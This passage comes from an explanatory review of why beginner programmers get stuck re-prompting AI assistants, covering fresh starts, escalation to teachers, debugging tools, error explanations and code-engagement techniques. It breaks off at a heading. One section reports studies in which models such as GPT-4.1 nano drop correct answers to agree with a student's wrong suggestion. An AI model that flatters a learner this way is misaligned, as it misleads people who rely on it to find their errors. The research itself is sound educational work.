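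The curve does not prove that the conversation history causes the decline, because easy problems tend to get fixed first and later attempts are made on harder ones. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of fixing each of 50 easy problems and a 5% chance of fixing each of 50 hard ones on any attempt, regardless of the history. It would fix about 43% of the problems on the first attempt, 18% of the remaining ones on the second and 8% of those still left on the third.

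The better evidence comes from Adnan and Kuhn's test of fresh starts. At the calculated point, they cleared the history and gave the model only the original problem statement. The model still had six attempts in total, so a fresh start replaced attempts that would otherwise have gone to debugging. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with no fresh start, with one at 50% loss, and with one at 80% loss.

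| Model | No fresh start | At 50% loss | At 80% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 7B | 66.5 | 72.0 | 70.1 |
| Codestral 22B | 89.0 | 88.4 | 91.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 84.1 | 92.1 | 90.2 |
| Devstral 24B | 94.5 | 93.9 | 95.1 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 82.3 | 86.6 | 85.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| Mistral Instruct | 54.3 | 62.8 | 57.3 |
| Phi-4 14B | 93.3 | 93.9 | 96.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 94.2 | 95.1 | 94.5 |

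The average gain was about 4 percentage points with the earlier restart and 3.5 with the later one. Adnan and Kuhn write that all six models they evaluated improved, but their results cover nine, and two of those did slightly worse with the earlier restart, each by one of HumanEval's 164 problems. Llama's gain of nearly 10 points, or 16 problems, is much harder to attribute to chance.

The models that gained most still had many unsolved problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest of the 18, solved every problem within about two attempts, which left too few data points to fit a curve. Adnan and Kuhn acknowledge that the decay rates also depend on the set of problems. A teacher could reasonably tell students to consider a fresh start after two or three failed repairs, but the formula can't give an exact number for a different model and exercise.

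### What a fresh start cannot supply

Adnan and Kuhn's models restarted with a complete problem statement. A beginner often has only her own incomplete one. If she opens a new chat and again asks for code that averages the marks, the old guess is gone, but the model still has no rule about absences and has to guess again.

The new guess may be better, since replies vary. But if the model counts every absence as zero, she can start again many times without success. Every prompt the Codex students sent was in effect a fresh start, and students whose last prompt lacked a clue still failed more than half the time.

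A fresh start can lose information. If the learner added two requirements during the old conversation and then pastes only her first prompt into a new one, she loses both. Laban and colleagues therefore suggest that users ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it into one message, then take that message to a new chat.

The learner should read that summary before she uses it, because the model may have included its own guesses among her requirements. A line such as "count absent students as zero" would carry the original error into the new conversation. But the line could also help her diagnose the fault, because it states in plain words an assumption she would otherwise have to find in the code.

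### When the model adopts the learner's mistake

The learner can also introduce a wrong idea. If she asks "Is it the rounding?", the model may agree and change the rounding, even though the error is in the divisor. Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user sycophancy.

*Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) tested five OpenAI models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families on 14,042 multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to law. Each model answered every question without a hint, then again with an added remark from a supposed student. Some remarks suggested one answer ("Is it...?"), and others named two that the student was considering.

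GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model, answered 68% of the questions correctly without a hint. Its accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points when the student mentioned only wrong answers and rose by almost as much when the student mentioned the right one. It could therefore be right about 53% of the time for a student with a misconception and about 83% for one who already had the answer, a gap of about 30 points. For GPT-4o, the gap was about 8 points.

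When the models changed their answers, they usually switched to one the student had mentioned. GPT-4.1 did so for 6.2% of questions and GPT-4.1 nano for 18.8%, including changes to right answers. On one question, nano gave the correct option a 63.7% probability without a hint. When the student suggested a wrong option, that option's probability rose from 20.7% to 98.9%.

Larger models resisted suggestions better, but GPT-4.1 gave way slightly more often than the older GPT-4o. Arvin allowed the models to reply only with a letter, so they could not work through the problem before answering. An ordinary chat model that writes out its reasoning might do better, or it might argue convincingly for the student's mistake.

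Newer work suggests that the problem persists. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) argues for testing AI tutors specifically for sycophancy. The comparison of GPT, Claude and DeepSeek also found that models differ in how readily they give in. A model that never changes its answer is also unhelpful, because it won't correct a real error that a learner has found.

Arvin tested single exchanges, so his results do not show what happens when a learner repeats a mistaken diagnosis over several messages. In a real chat, her suggestion and the model's agreement would stay in the history. The vibe coder V5, who proposed adding delays when two operations were changing the same data, could have had the same difficulty. Opening a new chat would remove the earlier agreement, but a learner who still believes her diagnosis will probably type it again. She would give the model a better chance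 of finding the fault if she described only the marks she entered, the 56.25 that came out and the 75 she expected.

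## Why learners seldom turn to a person

A teacher could look at the beginner's averaging program, ask what result she expected and learn about the absent student within a minute or two. Yet beginners seldom escalate, or take the problem from the AI to a teacher, a teaching assistant or someone else who knows the subject. They seldom do so even when software displays the option prominently.

### An escalation button in a data science course

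In *Closing the Loop*, Phung, Brooks and colleagues (2026) describe adding an escalation button to a four-week online course at the University of Michigan. The course, part of a master's degree, taught Python for data science to 82 students. Students could click next to each programming question for a hint from GPT-4o on planning, debugging or improving their code. To prevent overreliance, the software limited them to three debugging hints, one planning hint and one improvement hint per question.

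Students could rate each hint as helpful or unhelpful. After an unhelpful rating, the software offered to send the problem to an instructor and warned that a reply might take up to 24 hours. The instructor would see the student's code and comments and the unhelpful hint, but not the student's name. Phung and colleagues made the requests anonymous to reduce the fear of being judged.

Students requested 673 hints and rated 146 of them (22%) unhelpful. They escalated 16 of those 146 (11%), all of them debugging hints. Nine students made all 16 requests. They had rated 46 hints unhelpful, so they escalated about a third of them. The rest of the class rated about 100 hints unhelpful and never escalated.

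In some of the 130 cases without escalation, the student will have found the fault on the next attempt rather than given up, and most of the class finished with full marks. Other students may have emailed an instructor or opened another chatbot, which the tool would not have recorded. But the escalation rate is still low for an option that was anonymous, appeared at the moment of failure and sent the code automatically.

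A hint arrived in about 20 seconds, while an instructor's reply took 13.5 hours on average, mostly because the instructor was offline. Once the instructor opened a request, the reply took 17.8 minutes. Phung and colleagues think the delay probably contributed to the low number of escalations.

### Why another prompt looks like the better choice

Suppose another prompt takes two minutes, including the time to test the result, and fixes the fault with probability p. Suppose also that a person will certainly fix it, after a wait of H minutes. A learner who tries one more prompt before asking will take, on average, 2 + (1 − p) × H minutes, which is less than H whenever p is greater than 2/H.

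The table applies this to several waits. The Illinois figures come from *Implementation of Split Deadlines in a Large CS1 Course* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024), which measured online office-hours queues on the days programming assignments were due. The last row is hypothetical.

| Source of human help | Average wait | Another prompt saves time if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan instructor, by message | 13.5 hours | 0.25% |
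| Illinois office hours, autumn 2021 | 57.5 minutes | 3.5% |
| Illinois office hours, spring 2023 | 23.2 minutes | 8.6% |
| Teaching assistant who passes every 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 26.7% |

In the 2025 Auckland course, a further prompt immediately fixed faulty code about a third of the time, which is above every threshold in the table, so one more try is often sensible. If the chance of success stays the same, another try is just as sensible after ten failures, because the time already spent cannot be recovered. Each step in a long loop can therefore be a reasonable decision. Even with a constant 5% chance, a learner would need 20 prompts on average, or 40 minutes, which is far less than 13.5 hours.

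Many learners also work when no staff are available. Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants*, studied a GPT-4 assistant in three computer science courses at the Colorado School of Mines in spring 2024. Students used it heavily from 6 p.m. to 1 a.m. They could rarely have asked a person at those hours, though this doesn't show that they would have.

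### Where the calculation goes wrong

The chance of success probably falls with each prompt, since repeated attempts at the same problem tend to succeed less and less often. Each failure also makes it more likely that the fault is one rewording can't fix. Suppose that any further prompt has a 30% chance of success for half of all faults, and that the other half depend on a fact the learner doesn't know is missing, so no rewording will help. Her first further prompt then has a 15% chance of success. After three failures, the fault is more likely to be of the second kind, and the chance is down to about 8%.

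In this example, she should join the 23-minute queue after three failures and the 58-minute queue after six. She should write to the Michigan instructor only after 14. If an assistant will come by within a few minutes, she should ask them without trying another prompt.

A learner who overestimates her chances will keep re-prompting for too long. If she believes that every fault is fixable, she will expect a 30% chance of success each time and never see a reason to stop. It is unclear how common this mistake is.

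Learners can keep prompting while they wait for a person, and the biggest flaw in the calculation is that it treats the two as alternatives. The Michigan students went on coding after they escalated in all 16 cases, and in 14 of them they did so within the first hour. They watched lecture videos in three-quarters of the cases and asked for more AI hints in about half. Asking therefore took only the time needed to write a request, since they could keep working during the 13.5-hour wait.

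A slow reply is therefore a reason to ask early. In just four of the 16 cases, students solved the problem before the reply came. If a request takes three minutes to write and a quarter of requests are unnecessary, the average time wasted is 45 seconds per request. In the other 12 cases, a student who had prompted for another hour before asking might well have stayed stuck for an extra hour.

But early requests would take much more of the instructor's time. The 16 replies took nearly five hours, at 17.8 minutes each. Replies to all 146 unhelpful hints would have taken about 43 hours in a four-week course.

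Learners don't always keep working while they wait. Gao, Lynch and Heckman, in *Too long to wait and not much to do*, studied online office hours in a Java course with 303 students in autumn 2020. Students saved new code to the course server during only 21% of waits. They may have worked on their own computers without saving to the server, but a live queue may also encourage people to sit and wait. Half of the students who cancelled a request did so within about 49 minutes. Gao and colleagues treat this as the limit of students' patience, although some may have cancelled because they had solved the problem.

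### Barriers other than time

Some learners do not realise that they need help, though most of the evidence for this predates chatbots. In *Novices' Learning Barriers When Using Code Examples in Open-Ended Programming* (2021), stuck students sometimes failed to recognise that they needed an example or could ask for one. *Exploring the Responses of Large Language Models to Beginner Programmers' Help Requests* (2023) reports that students on one platform asked for help with only 1.3% of 63,728 failed submissions. Students did not need help with many of these, since they also submit code just to check their progress.

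One remedy is to offer help before learners ask for it. *Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma* (2020) tested this in a tutoring program that predates chatbots. Students seemed to avoid help they needed on 26.6% of steps when they had to request hints, and on 12.5% when the program also offered them. Part of this drop comes from how avoidance was defined, because steps on which the program offered a hint did not count. Having to ask can hardly explain the Michigan results, because the software offered those students an instructor after they had judged the hint unhelpful.

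Learners also avoid asking people for help because they fear looking incompetent. This is an old finding, but in this case there is some evidence from AI users. Luik, Naruskov and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reported AI Usage for Learning in Computer Science Education*, surveyed 236 students in an Estonian database course in spring 2025. Students who found it more threatening to ask for help reported using AI more often and for more activities. The link was modest, and the calculation of how often students used AI appears to include only 137 of them. A general tendency to avoid asking for help did not predict AI use. The survey did not measure whether students stayed with AI after a wrong answer.

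In *Reducing Barriers to Academic Support*, a small British study, Gray and Hobbs (2026) found that 62.5% of computing students sometimes avoided asking for help when they needed it, and 75% felt anxious when they did not understand a topic. The study had 15 participants, although these percentages match a group of 16. They also cite earlier research in which the students who most needed help were the least likely to ask.

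Fear of asking for help seems to depend heavily on who is listening. Hou, Mettille and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Computing Students' Help-Seeking Preferences*, surveyed 47 students in North America in 2023. Thirty-two were comfortable asking ChatGPT for help, and almost as many, 31, were comfortable asking an instructor or teaching assistant in private. Only 22 were comfortable asking in front of other students.

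Asking a person for help again may be harder than asking the first time. Hou and colleagues interviewed a student who felt bad about repeatedly asking the same person for help and said he might stop. With ChatGPT, he often pressed the button that generates a new answer "over and over", although the answers were inconsistent. A beginner who has already asked a teacher twice may have a similar reason to go back to the chatbot.

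Learners find it hard to describe their problem to a person as well as to a model. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work in which most students gave too little detail when they signed up for office hours. Liu and colleagues saw a similar problem with AI, particularly in the introductory course, where some students pasted in code without asking a question. A teacher can look at the screen, notice confusion and ask what the student meant. But the learner has to approach the teacher first, and she may hesitate if all she can say is "it's still wrong", which she can send to a chatbot without embarrassment.

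Some learners want to solve the problem themselves. *Factors Influencing the Social Help-Seeking Behavior of Introductory Programming Students* (Kuperwajs Cohen, 2021) found that students first decided whether to involve another person, and then whom to ask. Wanting to finish alone affected the first decision. A chatbot may let a learner feel that she is still working alone, which would make another prompt more attractive, but this is a guess based on research that did not involve chatbots.

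### When the instructor's reply is wrong too

One of the Michigan researchers assessed all 16 instructor replies and rated only seven (44%) as high quality. The other nine were incorrect, unclear, not detailed enough or aimed at the wrong problem. Six of those nine followed an incorrect AI hint. Only seven of the 16 replies followed such a hint, so the instructor struggled most with the requests the AI had also got wrong.

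Students escalated only problems that GPT-4o had already failed to help with, so this result doesn't show that instructors are no better than the model. One instructor wrote the replies and one researcher judged them, and a flawed reply may still have helped. The format also made the instructor's job harder, because it required diagnosing the fault from written material and answering in a single message. The instructor said afterwards that it was unclear whether the conversation could continue.

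The best replies built on what the student had already tried. In the example Phung and colleagues give, a student who wanted to rank airlines by number of flights and by delays had created ranking columns but did not know what to do with them. The instructor explained how to sort by several columns at once and linked to an example.

Live help may work better because the teacher can ask questions. Students in the Java course rated 1,379 office-hours sessions. In 67% of them, they said they had finished or could now finish alone, and in only 3% that they had made no progress. However, they left 37% of sessions unrated, and a student's impression after a conversation is an easier standard to meet than a researcher's check of the reply. Human helpers can also end a loop without teaching much. *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails* (2025) cites observations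 that teaching assistants often supply the solution instead of guiding the student towards it.

Asking a person is therefore a good way to get a second diagnosis, but the learner still has to test it. In the worst case, where a low-quality reply is useless and each new request has the same 44% chance of a good one, a student would wait about 31 hours on average to get one that is good. Phung and colleagues suggest that instructors correct the student's code before writing feedback, which would show whether their diagnosis works.

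### Classmates and scheduled help

A classmate is often easier to reach than an instructor. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), a survey of computing students at several institutions, found that they still ranked friends and online search ahead of generative AI as sources of help.

But the classmate may consult a chatbot too. For *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025), Hou, Man and colleagues interviewed 17 students at seven North American universities in 2024. Thirteen said they had asked for help and been given AI output or told to ask ChatGPT, or had responded to others that way. One student put classmates' questions to ChatGPT and passed on the answers. A beginner who stops re-prompting to ask a friend can therefore end up with another chatbot answer, though the friend may write a better prompt. Another student said that people now mostly turned to friends when ChatGPT had failed, which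 is when a stuck learner needs them. The researchers call these accounts anecdotal.

Students may be reluctant to ask for help even from classmates in the same room who share their task. For *The Help Ladder*, Keelawat, Narlapati and colleagues (2026) watched ten teams of three students write a short program together without AI assistants. Students who got stuck tended to carry on alone, partly because they did not want to interrupt.

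The researchers then built a tool that detected when someone was stuck and invited a teammate to help, starting with the simplest fault. They compared it with a version that sent the same invitations but did not break the problem into steps. Across four teams, the average number of help sessions in 20 minutes rose from 2.75 with the comparison version to 6.00 with the full tool, and the number of faults fixed rose from 1.50 to 6.25. Most of the gain came from simple faults such as syntax errors. Teammates resolved fewer than 20% of the harder faults, which include the logic errors and missing requirements likely to keep a beginner re-prompting.

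When help is scheduled, learners don't have to decide to ask for it. If a teaching assistant speaks to every student every 15 minutes, no student has to recognise that she is stuck or admit it in public. A model that suggests asking a teacher helps only partly, because the learner still has to make the request. None of the studies here tested whether scheduled visits shorten re-prompting loops. In *Towards SocratiCode* (2026), one of two pupils who used an AI tutor thought human help two or three times a week would be enough, which is very weak evidence for any particular schedule.

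Teachers can also change when students seek help. In *Using Assignment Incentives to Reduce Student Procrastination and Encourage Code Review Interactions* (2023), a 10% bonus for early work drew students to office hours sooner and more often. Chen and colleagues split a class in half and set the two groups' deadlines a day apart. On deadline days, students got roughly twice as much help per minute of waiting as in the previous year. The average wait fell from 39 minutes to about 24 in the spring course. In the larger autumn course, it stayed above 50 minutes, enough time for a student to send 25 more prompts at two minutes each.

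## Interface changes that help a learner find the fault

When no teacher is available, changes to the software's interface can help a learner notice an error sooner, see where it arises, give the model better information or examine an answer before using it. Most trials of such changes used code that students had written or researchers had supplied, so they provide fairly direct evidence of whether a tool helps people debug, but only indirect evidence of whether it would shorten a run of re-prompts.

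### Showing that the answer is wrong

A failed test helps most when it shows the input, the expected output and the actual output together. For the averaging program, the learner would see the expected 75 beside the actual 56.25. *Designing for Novice Debuggers* (Kurniawan, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) describes CodeHinter, an extension with such a display that helps beginners debug Python in an ordinary code editor. In a pilot study with ten undergraduates in Singapore, all agreed that the test button helped them, and one repaired the faulty program without using any of the tool's debugging aids.

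In earlier studies, however, tests alone did not end the loops. The students who wrote prompts for Codex saw their failed tests, yet they left 43% of their problems unsolved. Zhou, Pankiewicz and colleagues found a similar pattern among students who wrote the code themselves in *Impact of LLM Feedback on Learner Persistence in Programming* (2025). Their platform, used in a first-semester C# course at a European university, displayed the input and expected result of every test. Some students still submitted seven or more attempts at a task without solving it, which Zhou and colleagues counted as wheel-spinning.

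A failed test does not show which line is at fault, and finding the fault seems to be harder than fixing it. Kurniawan and colleagues cite a 2008 study of novices at several institutions, in which students who found a fault could generally fix it.

Designers can make tests more informative by writing them in pairs. If the learner also runs the program on 80, 70 and 75 without an absence, it returns 75. The two inputs differ only in the absence, so she knows the absence is involved in the fault. None of these trials compared paired tests with single ones. Like single tests, pairs help only if someone has thought of absences beforehand.

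### Showing where the program goes wrong

Python Tutor, a website that visualises running programs, lets a learner step through the code and watch each value change. For the averaging program, she would see roughly this:

| Result the program has just read | Total | Number of students counted |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 1 |
| 70 | 150 | 2 |
| 75 | 225 | 3 |
| Absent | 225 | 4 |

In the last row, the count rises but the total stays the same. She can notice this without reading the code fluently, but she needs to know that the count should have stopped at three. In a program with hundreds of steps, she would also need to know where to look.

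A print statement, a line that displays a value while the program runs, gives her less information but takes less time. Two print statements just before the division would show 225 and 4. CodeHinter uses GPT-4o to choose up to three values worth printing and explains why they matter. It leaves her code unchanged unless she pastes the new lines in.

CodeHinter can also highlight up to three suspicious lines. It finds them with spectrum-based fault localisation, a method that compares the lines that run in failing tests with those that run in passing ones. One common formula gives each line a suspicion score:

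S = f / √(F × (f + p))

Here f is the number of failing tests that run the line, p is the number of passing tests that run it, and F is the total number of failing tests. Suppose the averaging program has a separate line that turns an absence into a zero, and the program passes three tests without absences and fails one with an absence. The separate line runs only in the failing test, so its score is 1 / √(1 × 1) = 1. A line that runs in all four tests scores 1 / √(1 × 4) = 0.5, so the method correctly ranks the faulty line higher.

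If the program divides by the length of the class list, with no separate line for absences, every line scores 0.5 and the ranking is useless. Kurniawan and colleagues note that the method also tends to highlight the line where a value goes wrong instead of the faulty condition that sent the program down the wrong path.

Another CodeHinter feature offers three candidate fixes, only one of them correct. For the averaging program, the options might be rounding the result, dividing by the number of marks present, and starting the total from the first mark. The learner picks one, and the tool immediately shows whether she was right and why. This gives her a hypothesis to consider when she has none of her own. But she can click until she finds the answer, which takes at most three attempts. The feature also depends on the model identifying the correct fix, and if nobody has given it the rule about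 absences, it may mark the wrong option as right.

Students in the pilot preferred some of these aids to others. All but one used the line highlighting, most of them several times. Half tried the candidate fixes and half tried the print statements, but only one opened Python Tutor from the menu. Six clicked a button that revealed the whole solution, although the researchers had encouraged them to use it only if they were still stuck after 15 minutes. One student said that someone desperate to finish in time would not want a quiz.

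These figures describe how students used the tool and what they thought of it. Kurniawan and colleagues did not measure whether the tool helped students find faults faster or debug better afterwards. The students worked on supplied programs with at most two wrong lines and ready-made tests, and seven of the ten had already written more than 500 lines of code for a project. A beginner with a long AI-generated program and no tests has a harder task.

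A debugging aid can also require skills that beginners lack. *Enhancing Debugging Skills with AI-Powered Assistance* (Artser, Karol and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that suggests breakpoints, places where a program pauses so the learner can inspect its values. The tool looks up or generates a corrected version of the student's program, compares the two, and marks the lines that differ, along with some that affect or depend on them. In the averaging program, it might suggest pausing at the division, where the learner could see the four.

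On 32 pairs of faulty and corrected programs, 90% of the tool's suggested breakpoints matched those two of the researchers had chosen by hand, and the tool found 70% of the researchers' breakpoints. In a 90-minute classroom pilot, however, only 8 of 20 students used it. Artser and colleagues think most of the others knew too little Kotlin, the language of the exercises, and got stuck on syntax errors, so they never had a running program to pause. Those who used the tool rated the breakpoint locations 3.13 out of 5 and the explanations 3.25.

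The tool also depends on a correct repair. When it has to generate one, a second model predicts whether the repair will pass the failed test, because this is quicker than running the test. In a sample of 1,796 generated repairs, only 70% of those predicted to pass did so. Breakpoints based on a wrong repair could send a learner to the wrong part of her program.

### Explaining error messages

When a program crashes or will not compile, beginners often find the error message hard to interpret. Several research groups have tested whether a language model can explain these messages better, with conflicting results.

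In *Not the Silver Bullet*, Santos and Becker (2024) gave 106 novices six faulty C programs to fix. GPT-4's explanations led to faster repairs than the standard compiler messages in only one of the six tasks, and expert-written messages worked best. *Navigating Compiler Errors with AI Assistance* (2024), a study of GPT-4 hints in a C# course, suggests the hints helped with some types of error but perhaps not with more complex ones.

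Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (2026), in *Beyond the Traceback*, tested whether the style of explanation matters. They recruited 103 people with some Python experience through a crowdsourcing website and gave each person one faulty program and up to three attempts to fix it. One program, for example, called a function named "maximum" instead of Python's "max". Participants saw the standard error message, a short practical explanation or a longer supportive one. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, wrote both kinds of explanation.

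| Group | Standard message | Short explanation | Longer explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-skilled (38 people) | 46% fixed the program | 54% | 42% |
| Higher-skilled (65 people) | 68% | 82% | 90% |

Participants rated the short explanations as clearer and less demanding, but the differences in success were not statistically significant. Among the lower-skilled participants, the percentages represent six, seven and five successful people, too few to show much about beginners. Across both groups, 60% succeeded with the standard message, 71% with the short explanation and 73% with the longer one. A benefit of that size would be useful, but a study with about 35 people per message could easily miss it.

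Rewritten error messages may help most when the original is misleading. For one of the four programs, Python's message pointed to the wrong line, while the rewritten messages pointed to the right one. Three of nine people fixed that program with the standard message, compared with 11 of 17 with a rewritten one. The sample is tiny, but the pattern is plausible because a clearer version of an adequate message adds little.

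In the largest trial, Wang, Mitchell and Piech randomly assigned types of error message in an online beginners' course with 8,762 students from 146 countries (*A Large Scale RCT on Effective Error Messages in CS1*, 2024, cited by Moraru and colleagues). Students who received GPT-generated messages repeated an error on their next attempt 23.1% less often than those who received standard messages. They also needed 34.8% fewer additional attempts to resolve an error (for example, about two instead of three).

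The trials measured different things, which may explain part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues counted attempts in a real course, whereas Santos and Becker timed repairs of set problems. A student who reads a longer explanation may need fewer attempts without finishing any sooner. In Moraru and colleagues' study, most participants either fixed the program at once or never did, so the number of attempts could not fall much.

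Zhou and colleagues' trial is the most relevant to loops because it measured wheel-spinning. They randomly assigned 257 students to receive either standard compiler messages or the same messages plus an explanation from GPT-4. For a missing semicolon, the explanation would describe the error, suggest a fix and give the general rule about semicolons. The GPT-4 group received these explanations only in the first half of each course module.

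The explanations lowered the rate of wheel-spinning by about 2.5 percentage points, from 8.6% of tasks to 6.1% for a student with a pre-test score of zero in the researchers' statistical model. This result is tentative, because Zhou and colleagues tested eight measures of persistence and this one passed the usual threshold for significance by only a moderate margin. Once the explanations stopped, the two groups no longer differed significantly on any of the eight measures. The explanations had apparently helped students get past individual errors without making them better at handling later ones.

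None of this helps directly with the averaging program, which runs without crashing, so there is no error message to explain. Code from a current model usually compiles, so a beginner who is re-prompting will often have a silent fault like this. Explained error messages are more useful to vibe coders, who may paste one crash report after another into a chat.

### Helping her revise the request or the code

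The message box of an ordinary chat accepts "still wrong, fix it" without complaint. A structured form could instead ask the learner for the pieces of information that a repair needs:

| Field | The learner's entry |
|---|---|
| Input | 80, 70, 75, absent |
| Expected output | 75 |
| Actual output | 56.25 |
| Conditions missing from the request | (blank) |

Only the last field requires a diagnosis, and the learner can leave it empty. The interface could fill in the other three automatically from a failed test. Since 225 divided by three is 75, the model can probably infer that it should leave out the absent student. The form gives the model a clue that the learner has not managed to put into words, and missing clues were the main weakness of the failed Codex prompts.

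One example can fit several rules, though. A program that always drops the lowest result would also return 75 here, because it would drop the zero, but in a class with no absences it would wrongly discard a real mark. The form should ask for a second example where possible. The form does not help if the learner does not know the expected output, and it does harm if she enters a wrong one.

None of the trials described here tested this form with novices, but it resembles a classroom framework from 1987 for teaching children to debug, described by Kurniawan and colleagues. The children first tested the program, then answered questions such as what the problem was and what type of fault could cause it. A form in a chat would present those questions when the learner is about to re-prompt. It is unknown whether she would answer them or type "wrong" in every field.

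If the learner can edit the code directly, she can skip the next prompt. Once she has seen the four in the trace, she can change the divisor to the number of marks present without touching the rest of the program. Novices in the Auckland courses could edit code directly, but they chose when to do so, so their results do not show whether editing works better than re-prompting. Editing fails when the learner cannot connect what she has seen to a line of code.

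Two smaller features can make an edit easier. The tool can highlight the lines that differ between two versions of a program, so a learner can see what a rewrite changed. It can also rerun the tests after every edit, which would show her at once whether changing the divisor fixed the average or broke something else.

A restart button, like the one in the Auckland tool, clears the model's wrong guesses but also anything useful the learner has added. Branching is meant to avoid this loss. The learner saves a checkpoint in the conversation, tries an idea in a separate branch, and returns to the checkpoint if the idea fails.

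In the averaging example, she might save the conversation after describing the marks and before the model writes any code. In one branch she asks about rounding, and the average is still 56.25. She then returns to the checkpoint and, in a new branch, asks the model to leave out absent students. The model now receives neither the faulty program nor the discussion of rounding.

Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari (2025), in *Context Branching for LLM Conversations*, built a system for branching conversations and tested it on 30 scripted software conversations with GPT-4. Each script began with a problem, moved through three unrelated topics, and returned to the original problem with a final question. In the branched version, the unrelated topics stayed in separate branches, which reduced the history before the final question from 31 messages to 13. GPT-4 also scored the answers from 1 to 10.

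The average score rose from 8.46 to 8.67, or 2.5%. Most of the gain came from how well the answers stayed on topic and used the relevant history, while accuracy barely changed (9.03 and 9.07). Twenty conversations improved, nine stayed the same and one got slightly worse. The paper describes some of these effects as large, but they are large only relative to the variation between conversations.

The test provides little evidence about stuck beginners because it had no human users. It also removed irrelevant topics, whereas a beginner's history contains failed attempts at the same problem she is trying to solve. Those attempts may mislead the model more than a digression about web frameworks would, so branching could help her more. But the script always placed the checkpoint before the digressions, while a real learner has to work out where the conversation went wrong. If she saves her checkpoint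 after the model's first program, every branch from it will contain the faulty division. The interface could prevent this by automatically saving a checkpoint before each reply that contains code.

### Making the learner explain or predict the code

Some tools make the learner work with an answer before she can use it. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared seven ways of doing this, including typing over the code, putting scrambled lines in order, answering questions about it and finding errors the tool had deliberately added.

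Two techniques seemed the most promising. In "trace-and-predict", the learner steps through the program and has to predict some of its values. Asked how many students had been counted after the absence, she would answer three, and the tool would show four. This mismatch leads her directly to the fault. In "lead-and-reveal", she works out what each step should do before the tool reveals the corresponding line. A question about what to do with an absent student could make her state a rule she had left out of her prompt.

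Kazemitabaar and colleagues tested the techniques on students in a university data structures course, who were past the beginner stage but still learning the material. In the first study, 82 students each practised with one technique or with ordinary AI-generated code, then wrote similar programs without AI. In the second, 42 students used revised versions of the two favourite techniques and ordinary AI-generated code, then filled in missing lines in related programs.

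| Technique | Score without AI, first study | Score without AI, second study | Time with the technique, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI-generated code | 31.5 | 57.6 | 7.8 minutes |
| Lead-and-reveal | 58.3 | 55.0 | 14.3 minutes |
| Trace-and-predict | 54.1 | 64.3 | 20.9 minutes |

None of the differences in score was statistically significant. The first study had only 10 or 11 students per technique, so its large gaps could be due to chance. In the second study, lead-and-reveal scored lowest. The differences in time are much clearer. Lead-and-reveal took 1.82 times as long as ordinary code, and trace-and-predict took 2.66 times as long. Over ten tasks, lead-and-reveal would add about one hour and trace-and-predict about two. Trace-and-predict also increased the students' reported workload, while lead-and-reveal did not.

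Lead-and-reveal may have one benefit for learners who might otherwise overestimate themselves. Students' confidence that they could write similar code correlated slightly more strongly with their later scores when they used this technique (0.26) than when they saw ordinary code (0.16). Both correlations are weak, and the researchers do not report a test of the difference.

The technique most like dealing with a wrong AI answer did badly. The tool added three or four errors to the code and asked students to find them. Several students found this confusing, and average frustration was 72.7 out of 100, compared with 46.7 for ordinary code. The hints became more direct until they gave away the correction, and one student said this removed the need to think. Practice in finding faults may still be worthwhile. These students also lacked a proper debugger, and some complained about that.

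Kazemitabaar and colleagues assumed that the AI-generated code was correct and prepared it in advance for consistency. That assumption matters for re-prompting loops, where the code may be wrong. If the averaging program counts an absence as zero, lead-and-reveal may generate its questions from that program and mark "count it as zero" as the right answer, so the learner would spend 14 minutes learning the model's mistake. In the first study, students who used trace-and-predict ran the finished code only 0.6 times on average, compared with 3.9 times for those with ordinary code. They had already watched it run, but only on the tool's sample input, which might not include an absence.

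*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) reports a stronger result from an experiment with 78 students and recent coding-course graduates. The participants could write basic JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, a framework for building web pages. One group worked without AI, another used Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely, and a third used it with an "explanation gate".

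The gate appeared whenever at least two lines or 50 characters of code entered the editor at once, which the tool treated as a sign that the code was AI-generated. The participant had to explain in her own words why the code worked. GPT-4o scored the explanation from 1 to 5. If the score was below 3, the tool asked guiding questions and kept the code locked until she gave a better explanation.

Both AI groups built more working features than the group without AI, and the gate did not measurably reduce what participants achieved. Everyone then had 30 minutes to maintain a program without AI. In the group with unrestricted AI, 77% failed, compared with 39% in the group with the gate. If the three groups were equal in size, that is about 20 of 26 people with unrestricted AI and about 10 of 26 with the gate. The gate annoyed most participants at first, so a learner who is free to choose might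 switch to a chat without one.

The maintenance task required participants to repair code without asking a model, which is close to the skill a stuck learner needs. But Sankaranarayanan did not measure re-prompting, and the gate checks whether a learner understands the code, not whether the code is right. For the averaging program, the learner could write, "It adds up the marks and divides by the number of students on the list, so every student counts equally." This explanation would earn a score of 3 because it connects cause and effect. Only a score of 4 requires her to begin considering unusual cases or possible faults, so the gate would probably let the wrong program through.

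A designer could raise the pass mark to 4 or ask a more pointed question, such as what the program does when a mark is missing. The tool could also wait until a test has failed before asking for an explanation, which neither experiment tried. The learner would then know that the code contains a fault and would spend the extra minutes only on answers that need them.

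## Changes in how the model responds

A developer can also change the model's replies without changing the interface, usually by adding to the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the learner's first message. The additions might tell the model to write less, express uncertainty, ask a question before it answers, stop proposing fixes after several have failed, or suggest a person who could help. They take little effort to write, and a learner can type most of them into an ordinary chat herself. But researchers have mostly tested them on single answers, and much less on learners who are already stuck.

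### Shorter replies and stated uncertainty

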